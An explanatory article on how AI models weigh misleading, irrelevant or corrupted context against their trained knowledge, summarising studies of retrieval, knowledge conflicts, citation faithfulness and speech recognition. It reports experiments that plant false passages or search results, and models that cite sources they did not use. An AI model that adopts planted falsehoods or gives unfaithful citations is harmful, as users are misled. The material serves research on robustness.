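# How AI models respond to misleading, irrelevant or corrupted context, and how they learn to rely on it

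## What is a conditioned model, and how far should it trust its context?

Many AI models answer using two sources. The first is what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The second is material that a person or another program supplies with the task, such as a document from a search, a description of a video, a hint or an instruction. Researchers call this material context, or side information, and a conditioned model is one whose output depends on both the context and the task input. Context lets a model use facts that are newer or more specific than those in its training data. It can also introduce errors, because documents can be false, descriptions can belong to the wrong video, and the person who gives a hint may be guessing.

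A pretrained model, one already trained on a large general collection of data, assigns a probability to each possible output y given a task input x. This probability is written p(y | x) without context and p(y | x, c) with context c. For example, a model asked in which year a certain town's bridge opened might give 1931 a probability of 0.8 and 1936 a probability of 0.2. Adding a page from a local history website, with the date 1936 on it, before the question changes these probabilities. The model's context reliance is how far they change while the question stays the same. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a "persuasion score", which is zero when a context leaves the distribution of answers unchanged and rises as the context shifts it. The score does not measure whether the model should have changed its answer probabilities.

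### Documents, video titles and instructions

The most familiar conditioned models are language models that answer with the help of a search. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method under the name retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Their system has a retriever, which compares the question with 21 million short passages from Wikipedia and picks out the closest few, and a generator, which receives the question and a passage as one string of text and writes the answer. Here x is the question and c the passage. One version of the system then combines the passages by weighting the answer that each one leads to:

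p(y | x) ≈ sum over passages c of p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

The weight p(c | x) measures how well a passage fits the question. The formula has no separate term for whether the passage is true.

The generator also has parametric knowledge, or memory, which consists of facts stored in its weights. When Lewis and colleagues gave the underlying language model only the words "The Sun", without any documents, it completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*. On a set of real search questions, the full system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

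*End-to-End Speech Recognition Contextualization with Large Language Models* (Lakomkin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that transcribes the speech in a video and can use the video's title and description as context. The audio is x, the title and description are c, and the transcript is y. A title helps with names and rare words that are ambiguous from the sound alone. But only about a quarter of the training videos had a title or description, and the researchers note that this text does not always match what people say in the video.

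The system was made by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a narrower task. The language model's 6.7 billion weights stayed fixed, while training adjusted 30 million additional weights and the part that processes the audio. The title influences the transcript through attention. For each new word, the network computes a score for every earlier piece of its input, including both title and audio, and mixes in information from those pieces in proportion to their scores. Attention has no built-in test for truth, so a model has to learn any distinction it makes between good and bad context. Corrupted training data can therefore change how strongly the model relies on context afterwards.

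In robotics the context is often a command. *FoveaVLA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2026) defines a vision-language-action model as one that takes camera images, the robot's state and an instruction in ordinary language, and produces a short sequence of movements. The images and the robot's state are x, and the instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", is c. Unlike a document or a title, which is evidence about the right output, the instruction determines what the right output is. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) treats the instruction as an implicit description of a goal, and the task as complete when the state of the world matches the intent behind the words. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether an instruction is 90% reliable, unless the doubt is about who wrote it or whether the robot received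 it intact.

### The ways context goes wrong

Bad context comes in several kinds, and a model can cope with one and fail on another.

| Kind | What is wrong with it | Example for the bridge question |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | It carries no evidence about the correct answer | A passage about the town's football club |
| False | It supports a wrong answer | A page with the date 1936, when the bridge opened in 1931 |
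| Mismatched | It is genuine but belongs to a different example | An accurate page about another town's bridge |
| Noisy | It is the right material in damaged form | A scan of the right page with garbled digits |

These kinds of context overlap. A mismatched page is often merely irrelevant, but if the two bridges share a name, it works like a false one. A false page can also be relevant. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, count a passage as relevant if it logically entails an answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. They separate easy irrelevant passages, which are about something else entirely, from hard ones, which cover the same topic or even the same people and places but don't contain the answer. They draw the easy ones at random from other examples in the same dataset, so these passages are both mismatched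 and irrelevant.

One of the researchers' hard cases pairs the question "How has British art survived in Normandy?" with a passage saying that *Norman* art survived in *Britain* mainly as stonework and metalwork. Their own model, which they had trained to set irrelevant passages aside, answered "In museums". They compared it with three language models, all old by now, which answered with stonework and metalwork. Those three models showed over-reliance, which means following context that the model should ignore. Under-reliance is ignoring context that the model should follow, as when it names last season's football champions although this season's final table is in its input. One model can make both errors on different questions, so a low rate of one doesn't imply a low rate of the other.

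Researchers commonly classify contradictions using a scheme from a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, which *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) restates. In a context-memory conflict, the supplied context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. In an inter-context conflict, two retrieved passages contradict each other. An intra-memory conflict lies within the weights, as when the model answers 1931 to one phrasing of a question and 1936 to another. These labels don't show which claim is correct. A context-memory conflict can occur between an outdated memory and a current document, or between a sound memory and a false document.

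### A worked standard

Judging whether a model relies too much or too little on its context requires a standard for the right amount. Probability theory supplies one when the source's reliability is known. In the bridge example, suppose that 1931 and 1936 are the only possible answers. The model gives its own answer, 1931, a probability of 0.8, while the website gives 1936. Suppose also that such websites are right 90% of the time and give the other date otherwise.

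The website could give 1936 in two cases. Either 1936 is correct and the website is right, which has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, or 1931 is correct and the website is wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The probability of 1936 is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, and the model should change its answer. If such websites are right only 60% of the time, the two probabilities become 0.12 and 0.32, and the probability of 1936 falls to about 0.27. The model should then keep 1931, with slightly less confidence than it had before reading the website.

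| How often the source is right | Probability of 1936 after reading it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.27 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

The break-even point is a source accuracy of 80%, the same as the model's confidence in its own answer. With two possible answers, a source that is right half the time gives no information, so it should not change the model's confidence. A source that is usually wrong should make the model more confident in 1931.

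In odds form, the rule is to multiply the prior odds of the context's answer by r / (1 − r), where r is the source's reliability. For the better website that gives 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, which is again a probability of 0.69. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) derives a general form, in which the correct multiplier also depends on how likely the source is to make this particular mistake when it is wrong. With two answers only one mistake is possible, so the extra term drops out. With four answers and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the multiplier becomes 3r / (1 − r). A source that is right 60% of the time should then raise an answer's probability from 0.2 to about 0.53, because a mistaken source would give that answer only one time in three. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses this four-answer formula as its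 benchmark for hints on multiple-choice questions, and finds that the small models tested respond to a source's stated accuracy much less than the formula requires.

An answer that the source often gives by mistake deserves less weight than the even-spread formula gives it. Mistakes that the source and the model share are worse still. Kawada and Kellis describe a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct result is 127. If the model already leaned towards 137, the calculator's output reinforces that error, whereas a random wrong number would not. The model could also redo the sum, and when it can check the context in this way, the source's reliability is only a starting point.

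The calculation rules out a fixed policy of always ignoring context or always following it. Suppose the model's probabilities are calibrated, so that answers to which it gives 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Ignoring all context then yields 80% on questions like the bridge, while following all context yields 90% with the better websites and 60% with the worse ones. Even with a single known source, neither policy is best if the model's confidence varies between questions. Suppose the model is 95% sure on half of its questions and 55% sure on the rest, and the source is right 80% of the time on both halves, with errors unrelated to the model's. Always ignoring the source gives 75% correct, always following it gives 80%, and following it only where the model is unsure gives 87.5%.

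Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the aim "situated faithfulness", meaning that the model's reliance on context should vary with its confidence in its memory and in the context. They ask each question twice, once with a correct context and once with an incorrect one, and average the two accuracies. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly from memory can reach at most 90% on this measure, because an incorrect context cannot help with the questions it would have missed anyway. Always following the context scores 50%, and always ignoring it scores 80%, because half the contexts in the test are incorrect. If nine in ten were correct, always following would score 90% and always ignoring would still score 80%. A robustness score therefore needs to be read together with the share of correct contexts in the test.

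Ordinary users hold a similar but stricter standard. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) put three norms to 299 American users of language models, who endorsed all of them. A model should adjust its beliefs more when a source is more reliable, adjust them more when a claim brings it closer to the truth, and keep a correct answer when someone contradicts it. The first norm follows from the calculation above, but the third doesn't. If the bridge did open in 1931 and a website that is right 90% of the time wrongly gives 1936, a model that weighs the evidence properly will give up a correct answer, though it gains from the same rule on most other questions. Counting every abandoned correct answer as a fault is a fair way to measure outcomes, but it doesn't measure how well the model weighed its evidence.

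In practice, the model isn't given r and has to judge it from cues such as the kind of source. Anthropic tells its Claude models that they may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. It also wants them to treat an instruction inside a shared email or document as information about that document, not as a command from the user.

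### The user's purpose

All of this concerns which answer is true, but users often want something else. Sun and colleagues use a passage that says a dance party among tiny aliens made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The dance party is the correct output if the user asks the model to copy out the sentence that gives the cause, or to answer based only on the passage. If the user wants the model's own knowledge and the passage is a distraction, the correct output is the answer the model would give without the passage, for instance that boulders from an asteroid impact made the grooves. If the user asks for both, the model should give both answers and point out the contradiction.

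A model that faithfully summarises a false document has done its job, but it makes an error if it repeats the document's claim as fact. The two outputs may differ only by a phrase such as "according to the website". Anthropic bases the distinction on what the model asserts. In its view, a model can explain what a tarot card means without vouching for tarot, because the framework is clear to both the model and the user.

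Purpose also explains why Li and colleagues want a model to put relevant context first, its own memory second and irrelevant context last. In one of their examples, the question is which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, and the researchers have edited the passage to replace Pink Floyd with The Rolling Stones. They count "The Rolling Stones" as the right answer because they want the people who run a model to be able to correct its outdated facts by supplying text, without retraining it. That works only if the model follows the text over its own memory. In the terms of the calculation, they assume a source with r close to 1. This is reasonable for a vetted list of corrections, where answering "Pink Floyd" would be under-reliance, but the same answer would be good judgement if the passage came from a page on the open web.

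## How can we tell whether a model uses the context it is given?

The direct way is to keep the task input x fixed, change the context from c to c′, and compare the model's outputs over many examples. Since only the context changes, a systematic difference in the outputs must come from it.

Records of ordinary use seldom show whether a model uses its context. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, studied a transcription tool whose only operator had attached names, a biography and a word list to 250 of 251 projects. They had almost no projects without context for comparison, so they ran the same recordings through the tool again with the context removed. Repeat runs with identical settings differed more than runs with and without context did. A test that changes the context in a system like this therefore also needs several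 runs with the original context, to measure how much the output varies when the context stays the same.

### A ladder of altered contexts

What the test shows depends on what replaces the original context. Suppose the question is again when the bridge opened, and a search has found a page with the correct date, 1931.

| Context supplied | Example | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The page with 1931 on it | The starting point |
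| Removed | Nothing | Against the original: the total effect of having the page |
| Random | Unrelated words, as long as the page | Against removed: the effect of extra text as such |
| Mismatched | An accurate page about another town's bridge | Against random: whether plausible text misleads more than gibberish |
| Subtly wrong | The same page with 1931 changed to 1936 | Against the original: whether the answer follows the date on the page |
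| Ideal | One sentence with the correct date | Against removed: how much the model can gain from context at all |

Removing the page takes away its information but also shortens the input, and length alone can affect a model. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) put worked examples before a classification task and measured how far they moved the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes just before answering. Random text of the same length reproduced 79% of the movement in Llama 3.3 70B but only 14% in Granite 8B. Random text is also an imperfect control, because it differs from real examples in grammar and vocabulary as well as meaning. Ovcharov suggests shuffled examples, or real examples with wrong labels, as finer controls.

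### Adoption rate and memorisation ratio

When the altered context supports one particular wrong answer, researchers can count how often the model gives it:

adoption rate = answers that match the planted answer / cases in which the model saw the planted answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, edited the web search results that 14 language models received. For a question about the German chancellor, for example, the edited results named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. On average, the models adopted such plausible errors 68.0% of the time (the adoption rate). Some of these answers may have come from memory, since a model whose training data ended during Scholz's time in office could name him without reading the search results. The researchers therefore also report an override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions that the model answered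 correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. For web search, the override rate was 56.4%. When the tool was a second language model that summarised documents, the adoption rate was 40.1% and the override rate was 26.8%.

A high override rate is stronger evidence of over-reliance than a high adoption rate. It isn't proof, though, because even a model that weighs evidence properly will sometimes give up a correct answer.

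An older measure counts how often memory beats the context. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly with a passage in front of it, and replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In one example the passage then had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". If p_o is the share of answers that match the original name and p_s the share that match the substitute, then

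memorisation ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Ignoring answers that match neither name, the ratio is 1 if the model always gives the original answer and 0 if it always gives the substitute from the passage. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions in 100, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, its ratio is 20/70, or 0.29, and its adoption rate is 50%. A model that gives the original to 2, the substitute to 5 and something else to 93 has the same ratio but an adoption rate of 5%. One of the models in the study, all of which are now old, rarely gave the substitute more than half the time and gave the original at most about 20% of the time, so many of its answers matched neither.

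A low ratio is also hard to interpret. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* points out that the model may never have known the original answer, in which case no remembered answer conflicted with the passage. Longpre and colleagues' selection doesn't rule this out, because a model can answer correctly by reading the passage without having the fact in memory. Yang and colleagues' attempts without the tool are a better check.

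None of these counts includes a judgement about what the model should have done. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for controlling context use, gives a model one point for following a relevant context, even a falsified one, or for keeping its original answer when the context is irrelevant. It therefore counts adopting a planted answer as a success, which Yang and colleagues' test counts as a failure.

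### Video titles and speech

In 2023, Lakomkin and colleagues ran most of these tests on their speech recogniser, which receives a video's title and description along with the audio. The study is early and uses the first version of the LLaMA language model, but few others vary the context in so many ways.

The measure is the word error rate, or WER. A program aligns the model's transcript with a correct one and counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I. With N words in the correct transcript,

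WER = (S + D + I) / N × 100%

If the speaker says "the bridge opened in May" and the model writes "a bridge opened May", one substitution and one deletion in five words give a word error rate of 40%. Inserted words also count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%. Without context, one of the two systems that Cochran and colleagues tested exceeded 100% on 5 of 19 recordings.

Lakomkin and colleagues used 3,200 videos with about 34 hours of speech. They chose videos whose title and description shared at least one uncommon word with the speech, so the context was useful more often than in an ordinary collection. They then changed the context at test time, without retraining the model.

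| Context at test time | WER | WER on rare words only |
|---|---|---|
| Original title and description | 11.22% | 23.88% |
| None | 11.98% | 28.64% |
| Random words | 12.07% | 28.85% |
| Matching rare words respelled | 11.89% | 28.31% |
| Similar-sounding rival added | 11.46% | 25.59% |
| Rare words from the true transcript | 10.50% | 19.54% |

The respelling test is the most informative about how the model used the text. When a rare word occurred in both the description and the speech, the researchers replaced it in the description with a word that sounds the same, such as "bawl" for "ball". The model could still work out what the video was about from the rest of the description, yet it lost 0.67 of the 0.76 points it had gained from the original context. The researchers infer that most of the gain came from copying words, and the numbers fit that well. However, the respelled words may themselves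 have hurt the model's performance somewhat, in which case the test understates how much knowing the video's topic helped.

The model copied selectively. When the description contained both "ball" and "bawl", the model lost only 0.24 points, about a third of the gain. Even when the context consisted of the rare words that the speaker used, the error rate on rare words was still 19.54%.

Random words raised the error rate by 0.09 points compared with no context, or nine more errors per ten thousand words. Lakomkin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can distinguish relevant from irrelevant context. This is a fairly easy test, though, because random words don't look like a title, and the researchers did not test a real title from another video. In *From Oracle to Noisy Context*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a different speech model irrelevant text in place of the transcript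 of the preceding sentences, and the error rate of their most robust version rose from 5.17% to 5.63%. Such a rise combines the loss of useful context with any harm from the irrelevant text, and separating the two requires running the same model with no context.

The no-context figure of 11.98% has its own problem as a baseline. A second model, trained without any titles or descriptions, scored 11.70%. The context-trained model was 0.28 points worse than this when its context was missing, although most of its training videos had no title or description either. Measured against the second model, the gain from context was 0.48 points, not 0.76. With only one trained model of each kind, chance may explain part of the 0.28-point gap. Lakomkin and colleagues left the gap to future work and suggested adding "jitter" (random variation) to the context during training. One way to do this is context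 dropout, which removes the context at random from some training examples.

### Extra text can help whatever its meaning

Doing better with context than without it doesn't show that a model used the context's content. A clear example comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well a sentence matches an image. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with labels such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the one with the highest score. *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu et al., 2023) altered images in 13 ways, such as by turning them upside down, and added a short description of the alteration to every label. It also tried a wrong description and a string of random characters.

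| Text added to every label | Example | Accuracy on upside-down images | Average gain over all alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 51.17% | |
| Correct | "upside-down" | 52.48% | 1.16 points |
| Wrong | "upright" | 52.19% | 0.57 points |
| Random | a string of letters and digits | 52.02% | 0.64 points |

More than half of the 1.16-point gain also appears with gibberish, so only about half a point can be attributed to the meaning of the description. Without the gibberish row, the whole gain would seem to come from telling the model about the image. On brightened images, gibberish helped more than the true description, with a gain of 1.23 points against 0.60. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) found something similar with descriptions of each class, such as its typical features, added to CLIP's labels. Randomly drawn descriptions, with the same set used for every class, could match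 or beat those that a GPT model had written for each class.

Language models show the effect too. *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (Cui and Chen, 2023) studied a system that decides whether a sentence describes two people as married. The system pairs the sentence with each of 41 hints, such as one about the two going on a honeymoon. It encodes each pair with BERT, an early language model, and passes all the encodings to a small classifier. With BERT's weights fixed, the hints raised the score from 52.9 to 63.5. Cui and Chen then replaced words in the hints with random ones, such as "honeymoon" with "frog". The gain shrank as they replaced more words, but even with every word replaced, the system did better than with no hints. On a second dataset, about diseases, replacing words made almost no difference.

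Cui and Chen conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the extra room the added text provides. This is plausible because the system gives the classifier 41 encodings instead of one, which is much more input regardless of what the hints say. But their marriage data show that the hints' meaning also mattered while BERT's weights were fixed. In another test, they replaced the hints with a few artificial words whose numerical codes started out random. These words did slightly better than the human hints when training could adjust their codes. With fixed codes, the score on the disease data fell to 45.4, below the 49.7 without hints. So extra input didn't automatically help, and the adjusted codes were no longer meaningless, since training had fitted them to the task.

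### A correct answer doesn't reveal its source

If the context gives a date as 1931 and the model answers 1931, the model may have taken the date from the context or from memory. It can be just as unclear why a model resists an error. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) had language models act as judges and gave them the case record and a lawyer's argument that contained a planted error. The error reached only 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. The paper notes that this low rate doesn't show whether the models checked the argument against the record or remembered the case from their training data. Changing the same fact in the record would help, because the record and the memory would then lead to different rulings.

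A citation doesn't prove that a model used the cited document, because the model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite whichever passage fits. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that document. The paper found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

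Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated their test with smaller models. One model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers copied four words of this answer into a passage about an episode of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that passage. Between 9% and 15% of the model's citations moved to an altered passage on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, as did 2.9% on a fourth set based on web pages. The test shows that some citations follow matching words, but not whether the model took Ledger's name from the article or from memory in either run.

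Khan and Bhuyan's study also shows why a rate needs a baseline. In one version, they planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited the passage every time, because the researchers had selected it for that reason. With them, it cited the passage in 79% to 90% of cases, so the planting lowered the rate. Without the baseline, those figures would look like a huge effect in the other direction. An adoption rate likewise needs to be compared with how often the model gives the planted answer when nobody has planted it.

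### Stable output can mean robustness or neglect

If bad context doesn't change a model's output, the model may have recognised the context as bad, or it may ignore all context. Testing the model with the ideal context distinguishes these cases. In *ProfASR-Bench*, Piskala (2025) tested Whisper-small, a small speech recogniser that accepts a text prompt, on synthetic recordings of professional speech. The table shows these results beside those of Lakomkin and colleagues. The two studies used different recordings, so only changes within a column are meaningful.

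| Context | Lakomkin and colleagues' model | Whisper-small |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.98% | 9.98% |
| Realistic | 11.22% | 9.95% |
| Bad (random words; wrong subject) | 12.07% | 9.95% |
| Ideal (rare words; full transcript) | 10.50% | 9.92% |

Piskala found that Whisper-small's error rate hardly changed even when the prompt was the exact sentence it was about to transcribe, which suggests that the model largely ignored the prompt. Testing only prompts on the wrong subject, such as cooking before a sentence about finance, would have made the model look robust. Similarly, a robot that makes the same movements after a nonsense instruction as after a real one is stable only because it ignores the instruction. Speech models can also rely too much on context. *ContextASR-Bench* (2025) reports that models hallucinated text when given detailed context, and attributes this to too much attention to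 the prompt.

A model may still be using its context even if the average error rate barely changes, because some outputs may improve while others get worse, or only a few words may be affected. When Cochran and colleagues gave gpt-4o-transcribe full context, the median change in its error rate was 0.6 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +1.0, so they could not detect an effect. Yet some words appeared in the transcripts only when the context supplied them, and errors on complete phrases from the word list fell slightly. Such phrases are too rare in hours of interviews to change the overall rate noticeably. Lakomkin and colleagues found that context cut errors by 6% overall but by 17% on rare words. A test of context use should therefore separately score the words that the context could affect.

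For some tasks, the output should change when the context does. *ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) tested programs that rate image descriptions written for people who can't see the image. A good description depends on the surrounding article. If a photograph shows a sculpture in a park, the description should cover the sculpture in detail when the article is about sculptures, but may only need to mention it when the article is about photographic composition. The researchers shuffled the articles among the images, which should have lowered every description's score. A scoring program based on CLIP lowered its score for 43.9% of the descriptions, and one based on a language model did so for 58.5%.

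Further training on altered examples and human ratings raised these figures to 48.8% and 65.9%. The test set was a fifth of 204 descriptions, or about 41, so the improvements amount to two and three descriptions respectively. After this training, substituting the wrong article changed the CLIP-based program's score for all but 9% of the descriptions, but it lowered the score, as it should, for only about half of them and raised it for about 40%.

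## What happens when the context contradicts what the model knows?

Two well-known studies seem to give opposite answers. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models often kept their remembered answer when a passage contradicted it. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models nearly always gave it up. Both studies used questions with short factual answers. Much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers made their false passages.

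### Swapped names and freshly written passages

Longpre and colleagues' program replaced the answer in each passage with a random answer of the same kind from the dataset and left the rest unchanged. The passage about the United States declaring war on Taiwan therefore still included the date April 1917, when the United States declared war on Germany. Human graders judged 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

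The models varied in how often they returned to the original answer. A model fine-tuned on news articles did so in up to 75% of cases. For a model fine-tuned on search questions, the memorisation ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had also occurred in its training data, but only 1.5% on questions whose answers had not. Much of the memorised information that this second model used instead of the passage therefore probably came from fine-tuning, not from general knowledge.

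Xie and colleagues asked each model questions without context and recorded its answers and the background facts it gave to support them. They then had ChatGPT write passages supporting different answers. One passage names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the government's official website. To keep only answers the model held firmly, they dropped any question on which it changed its answer after reading its own background facts.

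Xie and colleagues also tested the same models on passages with swapped names. One read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were especially likely to keep their own answers against such passages. Against two freshly written passages, their memorisation ratios were only 3.7%, 8.9% and 15.8% on PopQA, a set of 14,000 factual questions about people, places and creative works. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the swapped passages being less coherent, since the one about London still mentions a monument associated with Washington.

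However, the written passages also contain invented evidence, such as the government website. A reader who weighs evidence should trust a claim with an official source more than an unsupported one, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of coherence.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, come closer to separating the possible causes. They gave 31 open models a false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital. When they replaced the sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) that elaborated the same claim, every model became more likely to give the false answer. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

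To test whether length alone could explain why fluent passages worked on all 31 models, the researchers kept the short false sentence and put a paragraph about plant cells between it and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, an older model, the share of false answers rose from 29% to 93%. In the newer Qwen3 and Ministral models, the change ranged from a rise of 22.8 points to a fall of 38.8, so length can't be the whole reason.

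### When the remembered answer is also in view

A search usually returns several passages, and some may support what the model already believes. Xie and colleagues found that adding a supporting passage alongside a contradicting one raised the rate at which GPT-4 kept its original answer over the contradicting one from 8.9% to 65.4%, and ChatGPT's rate from 3.7% to 43.0%. They call this confirmation bias, which seems too harsh, because two equally reliable sources that contradict each other cancel out. A model that was more than 50% sure of its answer beforehand should then keep it every time, and by this standard GPT-4 still changed its answer too often.

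The effect of passage order is harder to defend, because the order was arbitrary. Llama 2 7B had a memorisation ratio of 33.3% when the passage that agreed with its memory came first, and 82.8% when it came second. GPT-4 was nearly unaffected, at 60.9% and 62.7%.

A model's own earlier answer can also compete with the context. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this with 450 PopQA questions, in three equal groups by how often people view the relevant Wikipedia page. The false context was a single sentence that named a randomly chosen person or thing of the right kind. Five models answered each question without context, and then in three further conditions:

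- with the false sentence alone before the question
- with a reminder of the model's earlier answer ("You said ...") before the false sentence
- in a conversation where the model's earlier answer stood as its own previous reply

The study used 9,970 calls to the models, including those in a later experiment on instructions. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | False sentence alone | After a reminder | After its own reply |
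|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

Jeripity Venkata concludes that a real earlier reply, unlike a mere reminder, makes GPT-5.5 and Claude stick to their own knowledge. But only the conversation introduced the false sentence with the words "New source disagrees", and some of the drop may come from that warning of a conflict. DeepSeek's 53.4% also overstates its resistance, since about a quarter of its replies in this condition matched neither answer.

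Rates near 100% are less alarming than they look because the prompt gave the models little reason to doubt the context. Someone who writes "The director of this film is X. Who directed it?" appears to have supplied the answer, as in a reading exercise. The models also answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without context, so they often had no correct answer to keep. Whether its original answer was correct made little difference for GPT-5.5, which gave up 98.2% of its correct answers and 98.3% of its wrong ones after a reminder. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model with a clear difference, giving up 56.6% of its correct answers and 83.0% of its wrong ones.

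The scoring was crude. A program searched each reply for the names, so it could misjudge replies that mentioned both and miss surnames of fewer than six letters. The contexts are much shorter than most web pages, and PopQA consists largely of questions about directors, authors and genres. The study also never varied the quality of the false evidence, so its explanation for the difference between Longpre's and Xie's results, again coherence, rests on comparing those two older papers. Fouilhé and colleagues' fluent passages are a more direct test of that explanation.

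### Famous facts, confidence and the size of the error

After giving their own answer, three models followed the false sentence much less often on popular questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 95.3% of the time on the least-viewed third of the questions and 71.7% on the most-viewed third. The rate fell from 94.6% to 71.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 84.6% to 53.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models were given only the false sentence, popularity had a clear effect only on Llama, perhaps because the other models already followed the sentence close to 100% of the time.

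Page views are a proxy for how often a fact appeared in the model's training data. Jeripity Venkata also counted how many times editors had changed the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The idea was that a model might have learned several competing versions of a frequently revised fact. The edit count predicted nothing once popularity was taken into account, but PopQA's facts are mostly stable, and the count covered the whole entry rather than the particular fact being tested.

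Fouilhé and colleagues found the popularity effect in 17 of their 31 models, but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B, the largest they tested. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly. Alternatively, their estimate of how often each country's name occurs in text may not match Qwen's training data. They also found that larger models kept their remembered answer more often. Some of the smallest models could not name the author of any book in the test even without a conflict, so they appeared to trust the context only because they had no remembered answer to keep.

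A more direct approach is to measure the model's confidence. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou asked six models, all now old, 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They altered the answer in a real document by varying amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so that "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface".

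| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a correct document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |

Claude Opus adopted about half as many errors as GPT-4o but accepted corrections equally often. This suggests that a model can resist false documents without ignoring true ones.

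The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its own answer before it saw the document. For each 10-point increase in this probability, the share of answers that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Models are right to follow the document less when they are more confident, but the effect is weak. In the bridge example, the model should switch completely from following the source to ignoring it once its confidence passes the break-even point. Part of the weakness may come from the measure, because the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

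Larger errors were also less persuasive. This makes sense because learning that a dose is roughly 30 mg gives a model strong evidence against 300 mg but little against 36 mg. Longpre and colleagues saw a similar effect with cruder errors. When their program replaced a number or date with a word, their model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. Small errors, which models are more likely to accept, are also the ones users are least likely to notice.

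### The same conflict in different tasks

In *Three Regimes*, telling the model which source to use made the largest difference. Jeripity Venkata tested two versions of the instructions on 100 of the questions. When told to answer only from the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. When told that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave it in 6.1% of cases, Claude in 7.6%, Gemini in 11.8%, Llama in 50.6% and DeepSeek in 70.8%. These figures leave out replies that gave neither answer; as shares of all 100 questions, they are 5%, 5%, 6%, 41% and 63%. Gemini can therefore disregard a false context when instructed to, although by default it followed the false sentence 96.0% of the time, even after giving its own answer.

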